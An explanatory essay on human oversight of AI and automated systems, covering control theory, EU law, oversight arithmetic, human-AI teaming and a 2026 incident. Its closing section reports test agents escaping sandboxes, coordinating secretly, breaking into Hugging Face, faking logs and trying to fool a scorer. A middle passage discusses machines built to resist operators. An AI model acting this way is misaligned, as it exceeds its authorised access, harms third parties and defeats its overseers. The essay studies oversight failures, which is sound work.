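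Tracing can fail even when some people understand a weapon and others accept responsibility for it. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited the weapon is but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it properly. The commanders do accept responsibility, but they had too little training and think the weapon is better than it is. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for it, so it is outside meaningful human control.

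A worker whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on satisfies neither condition. The worker would push it whether the target was a barracks or a school, so the push does nothing to make the system track the facts or anyone's reasons. The worker also doesn't know what the system can do, so nobody can trace the outcome to the worker's understanding of it. If the system is under meaningful human control at all, it is because of someone else, such as a commander who understood the weapon and restricted where it could be used.

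This makes the definition stricter than a requirement for human approval in one way and looser in another. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must start each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a highly autonomous weapon could one day remain under meaningful human control without this. They also deny that existing military procedures are enough, because a general under pressure to act quickly would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the laws of war in that place, and the chance that an enemy could tamper with its software.

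A system can meet their definition without being good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control over it and is guilty of a crime. The definition also leaves open whose reasons count. If a city's pumping system responds to the needs of farmers but ignores people who swim in the river, the two groups may disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this. Their conditions are most useful after people have agreed on what the system is for.

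### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
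- remain aware of *automation bias*, a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it safely to a halt.

For most systems this puts a person on the loop, since nobody has to approve each decision. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, because two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. But European or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes might lead to someone being detained.

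The article covers much of what tracing requires, because an overseer with all five abilities would understand the system fairly well. But it doesn't require overseers to know that they will have to answer for the results. It sets no minimum for how many of the machine's mistakes they must catch or how much time they get, so a company could build a good stop button and sell the system to an agency whose overseers are too busy to use it.

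None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the requirement starts on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as machinery. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes.

### A job that automation makes harder

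Bainbridge saw a basic problem with this kind of oversight decades before the Act. Engineers automate a factory because they consider its operators unreliable, but then leave those operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, including noticing when the machine has gone wrong and taking over.

People are bad at both monitoring automated systems and taking over from them. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that when almost nothing happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't watch it for more than about half an hour without missing things. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. And an operator who suddenly has to take over knows little about the state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process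 was doing.

Practice and better displays might solve those problems, but not another one that Bainbridge describes. Suppose a factory installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't verify each step as it happens. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, but the factory installed the computer because it didn't trust that judgment.

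Bainbridge suggests several remedies. Alarms can watch for rare events, though someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators can run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer can work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a failure would be too fast for anyone to handle, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

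These remedies show that Bainbridge is arguing against cheap oversight. A city could keep its water operators competent by having them run the pumps by hand for an hour a day. But the better the pumping system worked, the more this would look like a waste of money, and she notes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

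Danaher uses the word *algocracy* for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that a government's decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and he worries that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. He isn't imagining machines that seize power, and he thinks algocracy can do a lot of good. For example, an algorithm that searches financial records might catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss.

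He compares this to an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is space, so books may sit beside kitchen equipment. Workers understand why the company uses the system, but they can find things only by following the software's directions. Danaher thinks a rough understanding like theirs isn't enough when a government uses force. To treat citizens as equals, the government must let them examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, not just tell them that the algorithm usually gets good results.

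Danaher sees two difficulties with human review as a remedy. First, some algorithms are too complex for any reviewer to understand, especially when they interact with many others. A law could allow only understandable algorithms, but it might sacrifice some of the benefits of algorithms and would face opposition from companies and agencies. Second, if only a few experts can understand the algorithms, everyone else has to trust those experts, and rule by an educated elite would replace rule by algorithm.

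People already depend on experts for medicine, engineering and much of the law, so this may not be a new problem. Danaher replies that the present compromise isn't worth preserving if people can improve on it, and that data-mining could greatly widen the gap between experts and citizens.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes a different step, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as violations of the public's rights. For example, a woman who loses her licence and can't find out why has no way to appeal. If an official could tell her the actual reason and reverse the decision, it might not matter that nobody can follow every calculation. This reply is plausible, but it requires an algorithm clear enough for the official to know that reason. So a human reviewer can do little to protect people's rights unless the government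 also limits which algorithms it uses.

### A hundred checks a day

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials may overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in them. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because a person is supposedly checking them. Agencies and their vendors can also use the overseer to avoid accountability.

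Lack of time is part of the problem. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 20 are wrong. If one official has to approve them all in eight hours, she has about 29 seconds for each. If she needs nearly five minutes to judge a case properly, she can check only 100. If she picks those at random and judges every one correctly, she will still find only about two of the wrong recommendations and miss about 18. On roughly one day in eight, she will find none.

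She could do much better by choosing which cases to check. Suppose the software flags the 100 recommendations it rates as least certain, and 12 of the 20 wrong ones are among them. The table shows how many wrong recommendations would then get past her, and how many would if she recognised only half of the mistakes she looked at.

| Cases she checks | Wrong ones among them | Missed if she recognises all | Missed if she recognises half |
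|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 2 | 18 | 19 |
| The 100 flagged cases | 12 | 8 | 14 |
| 80 flagged, 20 at random from the rest | about 10 | about 10 | about 15 |

Better selection finds six times as many mistakes in the same working day. But flagging only helps with mistakes where the software's confidence is low. If it has an out-of-date address for someone, it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. The agency therefore has a reason to keep some random checks, even though they slightly reduce the number of mistakes found each day. In 50 days, 20 random checks a day would find about 9 mistakes that the flagging had missed, which might be enough for the agency to see what they have in common.

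The official could also check the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. Wrongly ending a disabled person's benefits does more harm than wrongly refusing a small refund, so she might find fewer mistakes this way and still prevent more harm. None of these methods helps much if she tends to agree with whatever the software recommends. A later section covers experiments on how often people do that.

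Green would shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. This might delay useful tools, and the public may not understand the evidence any better than Danaher's citizens understand the algorithms. But it lets the public refuse the whole system before it is used. Human reviewers would also remain valuable, because they can find out how common mistakes are even if they can't catch most of them.

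### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from 150 to 175, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

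American forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting and intelligence software powered by the company Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once and may have prepared targets in advance, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

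Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from press reports. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists the reported causes as outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, explains that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it. Headlines saying that the Pentagon blames AI go further than the reported findings, which include several human failures and which the Pentagon has not published.

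Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. Its position is consistent with much of the Bloomberg account, because software can work as designed and still pass on an old record. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right,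 but the records of the operation remain secret.

If he is right and the press reports are accurate, the military had a human in the loop and still killed more than a hundred children. The approval could not make up for a failure of tracking, because someone working from a record that still showed the old site would have seen the same information whether or not children were there. More time might not have helped unless the reviewer used it to look for newer evidence. Requiring a second look at every target with an old record or old satellite images might have caught the mistake, but flagging the software's least confident recommendations might not have.

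Supporters of human oversight can draw a different lesson from the same reports. If the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians, the people best placed to object were missing, and the remedy would be to bring them back. The reports don't establish whether anyone who approved the strike knew how old the information was and what Maven could not show them, so they leave open whether the tracing condition held.

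## The view that people and machines should be partners

People who favour partnership want humans and machines to work on a problem together from the start. An official who approves a machine's finished proposals comes in after the machine has selected what to look at and what to leave out.

### From Licklider to Friederich

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership he hoped people and computers would form to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larvae can't eat without the tree.

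In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, for example by finding data or plotting graphs. Once he had a graph, he could see the answer in seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to study partly by how much clerical work it would take. He studied only himself, but the results suggested that a fast machine could free people for the part of the work they were good at.

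J.C.R. Licklider wanted computers to do more than clerical work and to help people while they were still working out what to ask. The computers of his day could only solve problems that someone had already defined completely. People would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and handle rare situations that no program covered. Computers would test the hypotheses, run simulations and sometimes suggest what to do.

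But Licklider wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and he expected the partnership to fill the time before that. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would do little thinking of military importance on their own before 1980. Licklider wrote that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

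The engineer Douglas Engelbart focused more on improving people. In a 1962 report on "augmenting human intellect", he treated a person's tools, language, methods and training as one system that people should improve as a whole. In 1968 he demonstrated a computer with a mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents, meant to help people think through complicated problems.

Partnership's most famous success came later, in chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, according to *How To Become A Centaur*, he held the first game of "centaur chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. *Weak Human, Strong Force* (Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2005 tournament of this kind, open to anyone, which two amateurs with three ordinary computers won against grandmasters and supercomputers. Scharre (2015)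 and others have used the result as a model for the military. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of the player.

The philosopher Simon Friederich has taken the word "symbiosis" much further. In 2023 he argued that a very capable machine that always did what its operators wanted would be dangerous because it would give them enormous power, and sooner or later someone would use that power to set up a lasting dictatorship. Laws restricting its use would not help much, because the machine would go on obeying a leader who broke them.

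Friederich therefore suggests that if democracies let such machines be built, the machines should advance human welfare and respect people's rights rather than serve any particular person's intentions. They would resist anyone who tried to seize them, much as a good university resists politicians who want to dictate its findings. They would probably have some preferences of their own, perhaps about art or the size of cities, and people would freely go along with these in return. He presents this as an alternative to alignment, which he defines as obedience to operators. If alignment can also mean doing what people ought to want, his machines might count as aligned.

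A machine built to resist a dictator must also be able to recognise one. Suppose an elected government finds a serious fault in the machine and tries to correct it. If the machine mistakes this for a seizure of power, it will block the correction and escape human control, which its designers deliberately made possible. Friederich calls every step of his plan extremely hard, and later wrote that the development of such machines may have to slow radically for things to go well.

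### A tool, a team or a relationship

Engelbart, the chess players and Friederich describe quite different arrangements, which leave people with different amounts of control.

Engelbart's computer is a tool that extends a person's mind. The person decides what to do with it and judges the result, and so keeps control, at least while they can still tell a good result from a bad one. An essay by the design company iA cites Marshall McLuhan's warning that every extension of the body also "amputates" something. Cars, for instance, extended people's legs, and walking declined. A city engineer who always uses forecasting software may similarly lose the ability to forecast and then depend on the software's maker.

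Control of a team depends on who divides up the work and who settles disagreements. Licklider gave both jobs to people, but teamwork doesn't require that. If a machine plans a city's water supply and the staff turn the valves it selects, the machine is in charge even though they share the work.

In the symbiosis Friederich describes, people and machines can each make claims on the other. People can't simply give orders in such a relationship, so they give up some control by design. Friederich's argument doesn't depend on whether machines could have claims of their own against being controlled, because his machines would disobey to protect other people.

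### When a team beats both of its members

Suppose a machine reads 100 X-rays and gets 90 right, and a doctor working with it could correct 6 of its 10 mistakes. If she overrules it only in those 6 cases, the team gets 96 right. But if she also overrules it in 10 cases where it was right, the team gets 90 + 6 − 10 = 86, which is fewer than the machine gets right alone.

She may still have done better with the machine than without it. Suppose that alone she would get 80 right: the 6 that the machine misses and 74 of the 90 that it gets right. The machine's advice then raises her score to 86. A hospital that would otherwise rely on her alone gains 6 correct readings, but one that could use the machine alone loses 4. Researchers call her improvement *augmentation*, meaning that the team beats the person alone. They use *synergy* only for a team that beats both the person and the machine.

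A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes and someone knows whose answer to trust in each case. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show that a team that chooses between two answers by how confident each member is can beat both members only if the correlation between their errors is below a certain threshold.

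Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If the two trained at the same institution and use the same rules of thumb, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8, and comparing their confidence would probably not help, but with a correlation of 0.4 it could. When people who think alike disagree, it is often because both are guessing, so neither one's confidence is a good guide to who is right. Their simple formula for the threshold is exact only for members who do little better than chance, so a hospital can't use it to work out how different its doctors need to be from a machine that is right 90% of the time.

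Their result also leaves out teams that talk things over. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team can reach an answer that neither member first proposed. A doctor might mention that the patient has just returned from the tropics, and the machine might then suggest a disease that neither had considered. Such a team could also get some of the last 4 X-rays right, which it couldn't do by only choosing between the two original answers.

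### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both members by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI.

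Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time in both, and people saw its answers in the same way.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Thomas Malone's explanation for the pattern, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the machine. This is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of working together. Only three experiments gave people and machines separate parts of the task in advance.

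These findings may not apply to current systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments came before today's language models and mostly used systems that sort things into categories.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They covered 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier set. Again, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Teams did better when people and machines handled different parts of the task.

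So better machines have not removed the problem, although this evidence has gaps. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and those experiments may be unusual. Teams that divided their work may have had other advantages. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed experiments, which probably provide little evidence about the newest models.

Some recent teams of people and machines do better than either member alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared ways of managing a stock of goods. In each, a standard mathematical method made the first recommendation. Then a person decided alone, a language model decided alone, or the model advised and the person decided. Averaged over three scenarios, the person and the model together scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the two alone, which scored 0.484. Such gains are therefore possible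 even when a person has the last word, though three scenarios are too few to show how common they are.

We learn much less about teams from testing people and machines separately than from testing them together, even when one side wins easily. Suppose a machine correctly diagnoses 83 of 100 very hard cases, and doctors working without it get 36 right. Those scores don't show how many the doctors would get right with the machine's help.

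Neither figure measures how well a doctor does when working with the machine, and nobody can calculate that from these two. If the doctors' successes were independent of the machine's, a doctor would be right in about 6 of the 17 cases that the machine got wrong, and wrong in about 53 of the 83 that it got right. To improve on the machine's score, she would have to keep her own answer in those 6 cases and accept the machine's in at least 48 of the 53. If the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for doctors, she could correct even fewer of its errors.

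Such a test might also understate what doctors can contribute. A generalist can send a difficult patient to a specialist, and a doctor at the bedside may notice things that a written case leaves out. The scores would be strong evidence that the machine was better than the doctors at this kind of diagnosis, but researchers would have to test doctors and the machine together to find out whether they should be partners.

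### When the machine leads the team

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons, applied the idea of the centaur from chess to warfare. His centaur has a human head because people lead the team, while machines provide speed and precision. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) argues that many military teams will instead resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a man's body, because people will carry out directions given by machines.

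Their main reason is that AI has advanced faster than robotics. A computer can combine drone footage, satellite images and intercepted signals to rank targets faster than any officer. But robots still struggle to cross mud, clear a building or load heavy weapons. So in many kinds of fighting, the commander is easier to replace than the soldiers. Amazon's warehouses, where workers fetch the items that software assigns them, already work like this. So does much of the trucking industry, where algorithms choose the routes and sensors monitor the drivers.

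A machine can end up in charge without anyone officially putting it there. Suppose a soldier's headset marks threats and suggests where to move. It is usually right, and it uses sensor data the soldier can't see. Ignoring it might get other people killed, so soldiers learn to follow it, and eventually its advice has the force of an order. Armies that work this way may also win more often, which would push their enemies to do the same.

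Sparrow and Henschke also argue that commanders may have a moral duty to use machine-led teams if those teams suffer fewer deaths from friendly fire. Soldiers already follow orders that may get them killed. Many people feel that a machine should never send a person to die, but it is hard to state an objection that applies only when a machine gives the orders.

They also admit that the answer depends on where one draws the team's boundary. A machine that leads a squad might answer to a human officer, and a machine that commands an army might answer to an elected government. A machine would then command the soldiers, while the country would still control the war.

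In a debate with Sparrow on the U.S. Army War College podcast episode *AI* (2023), Scharre shares the worry but argues that societies can choose how they use a technology. China and the United States, for example, use facial recognition very differently. He thinks people should reserve some tasks for themselves even if machines could do them. Sparrow named one such task, saying that no country should let a machine decide to start a war.

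Sparrow and Henschke raise the possibility of an international ban on machine-led teams, or on using them for certain jobs, but doubt that it would be feasible. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, by three members of the US Army War College, accepts that machines may come to lead in fast, small-scale fighting, but proposes training and planning procedures that keep people in charge of strategy.

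This compromise fits what law and design can do. A government makes few decisions about starting or ending a war, and it can require named people to make them slowly. Designers can, for example, make commanders write down their own plan before they see the machine's. A soldier under fire has no time for that, and no law can make him doubt a headset that has kept him alive. The Modern War Institute essay notes that even in chess, people add nothing when they have less than a minute for each move.

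### When people no longer improve the result

The same has since happened to chess players with unlimited time. Scharre said in the 2023 debate that chess programs have become so good that the human partner "just gets in the way". This can happen even if the person is as skilled as ever. Suppose a doctor always notices 60% of a machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers. The table shows what she adds in 1,000 cases as the machine improves.

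| Machine alone | Mistakes she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 60 | 18 | 942 |
| 950 | 30 | 19 | 961 |
| 970 | 18 | 19 | 969 |
| 990 | 6 | 20 | 976 |

Once the machine is right about 97% of the time, it makes so few mistakes that her interventions do more harm than good. In reality this could happen sooner, since the remaining mistakes may be the hardest for her to see.

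A hospital could change what the doctor does. She could examine patients and give the machine information it lacks, without overruling its conclusions. She could also write down her own diagnosis before seeing the machine's, which would keep her in practice and might reveal a fault in the machine, while the hospital still acted on the more reliable answer. Kasparov has suggested that chess players could similarly become shepherds who choose the right program for each job. These roles might last longer, but machines could eventually become better than people at gathering information and choosing programs too.

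Choosing goals is different because, as with speed limits for driverless cars, accuracy can't settle which choice is best. A patient may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, however reliable the machine's forecasts are. Engelbart's kind of partnership can therefore continue after people stop being useful as problem-solvers, as long as they can still understand the options well enough to choose, though they would then be more like clients of a very good lawyer than colleagues of the machine.

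People might also keep a less accurate team because they want to stay capable of running things themselves. With the best machine in the table, letting the doctor overrule it adds 14 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. A city might accept that many extra mistakes in planning its parks, but few patients would accept them in cancer diagnosis. A company that accepts them may also lose customers to one that doesn't, as with the firms that each gain by delegating.

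Friederich's symbiosis could exist even if people didn't make the machines' decisions more accurate. Children and retired people have claims on others even when they aren't useful, and people could have similar claims on machines. The biological comparison is less reassuring, because the fig tree and its insect stay together only while each needs the other. If machines no longer needed anything from people, the relationship would last only if their makers had built them to maintain it or if people could still enforce it.

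## Whether failures so far were the machines' doing or the people's

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the agents "escaped its control". Others say OpenAI lost control of its own tools, and AInauten's *AI Civilizations* argues that grander names for the agents shift liability away from the company that ran them. Each description fits some of the facts, and the public record is detailed enough to check which.

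### From the first note to the break-in

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym. In each test, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be unusually persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

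Each agent had its own sealed-off virtual computer with no direct access to the internet, and OpenAI didn't intend the agents to communicate. But they could all install software from the same internal service. The table lists what the agents did alongside what people did, based on a technical report by OpenAI and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Agents | People |
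|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, left notes for each other in the shared service, then reached the internet through it | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and restarted the tests |
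| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found working Hugging Face logins | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut the agents out on the 13th |
| 13–19 July | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters | Hugging Face announced the break-in on the 16th, and an alert on the 19th led OpenAI to investigate |
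| 20–25 July | – | OpenAI connected the two events, announced its role on the 21st, and stopped all use of the research model by the 25th |

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

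The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but they don't know what it was.

### What the agents were after

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have hoped to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found, however, that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check *how* they got the flag.

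OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have handed in their flags and passed, so the attack gained them nothing.

Broken tests contributed a lot to this failure. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

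### The case for calling it an escape

These agents write out their reasoning as they work, and many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. A search of the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

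Some agents did observe limits. A few declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it judged that this would manipulate a real person, although the group was already using systems it had broken into. One stopped to write that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

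Reading the incident as an escape explains why OpenAI's repairs in early July didn't help. Staff closed one way out, and within about a day of restarting the tests, new agents had found another. This reading also explains why agents worked so hard on something other than their task. According to the escape argument, the cause is badly specified goals, and OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case an agent got hold of a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it into its answer and received a high score. Such cheating became more common as training went on.

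The agents acted against people's attempts to direct them by getting past barriers and ignoring instructions. There is much less evidence that they acted against attempts to *stop* them. Nobody ordered them to stop during the attack. They researched ways to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the records that the investigators read contain faked entries, but the faked entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the scorer, not people. When Hugging Face cut off their access, at least one agent assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

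### The case for calling it ceding

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In late May, a team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know about the board or what it meant. On 27 June the on-call staff were *on* the loop, and the test continued because they didn't halt it. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads agents' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

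Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after the FBI had heard about it.

These facts explain why the activity lasted so long but not why it happened, since a city's pumping software normally just keeps pumping when nobody watches it.

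Some of the human failures also don't fit the idea that people cede control *passively*. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for a sensible reason, since a test with all of them running wouldn't show what a model can do. One missed warning may be an ordinary mistake.

The better evidence that people are giving up control is that companies now run more agents than their staff can watch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The human error is clearer in these cases, because the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access when a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three of the cases but missed one from January, which the company didn't find until August.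 It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, far more than its staff could have read.

### Two causes that multiply

There may be no answer to what share of a failure like this was the machines' doing, because the break-in needed both agents that would attempt it and people who didn't catch them. Suppose agents try to break out in 10 of every 1,000 tests, and people miss one attempt in five. Two attempts will then succeed. Halving either the number of attempts or the share that people miss would prevent one of them.

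A more useful question is which cause is easier to reduce. In early experiments, OpenAI found that agents became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software that its customers' models run with. If that holds up, OpenAI had an easy remedy and wasn't using it on these tests. In the example, the remedy would cut successful break-outs from 2 in every 1,000 tests to 2 in every 100,000. But a company that also ran 100 times as many tests would have as many break-outs as before.

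### Six days on site

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. These limits left out the training runs in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had the records of about 1,300 agents, which OpenAI had selected mainly by searching for use of the message board, so they could conclude little about the tens of thousands of agents that never used it.

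The people investigating this loss of control couldn't read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose work they couldn't fully check. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The same model had powered some of the attackers, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

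The terms of the investigation matter even more when judging the cause. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response, or how the behaviour arose in training. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did, while most of what the public knows about the people's part comes from OpenAI. The company has admitted embarrassing things, such as the missed signs in May, but it chose what to publish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents.

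### Halfway to a takeover?

Cotra had expected to find a few agents stealing an answer key. After the investigation she wrote, as her personal view, that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test or opened a file it shouldn't have. In July more than a thousand agents worked together for days, passed projects on when their time ran out, and sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

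She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a *rogue deployment* by about the end of February 2027, meaning they could keep running inside an AI company secretly and without permission. She doesn't predict a takeover by then, but she worries that one could follow, and that later agents might hide too well for people to get such a clear warning again.

Nobody can measure "50% of the way", so the figure is best read as an expression of how alarmed a well-informed person was. The comparison behind it is stronger, though its weakest point is the inference from fooling a scorer to fooling people. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had been trying to, but the agents in the records mostly weren't trying.

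On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, *The first known runaway AI agent* (Willison, 2026) relayed the question of whether this was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt". The question was reasonable then, but a stunt is hard to believe now, because Hugging Face had reported the attack before OpenAI knew its own part in it, and outside investigators have since read the agents' reasoning.

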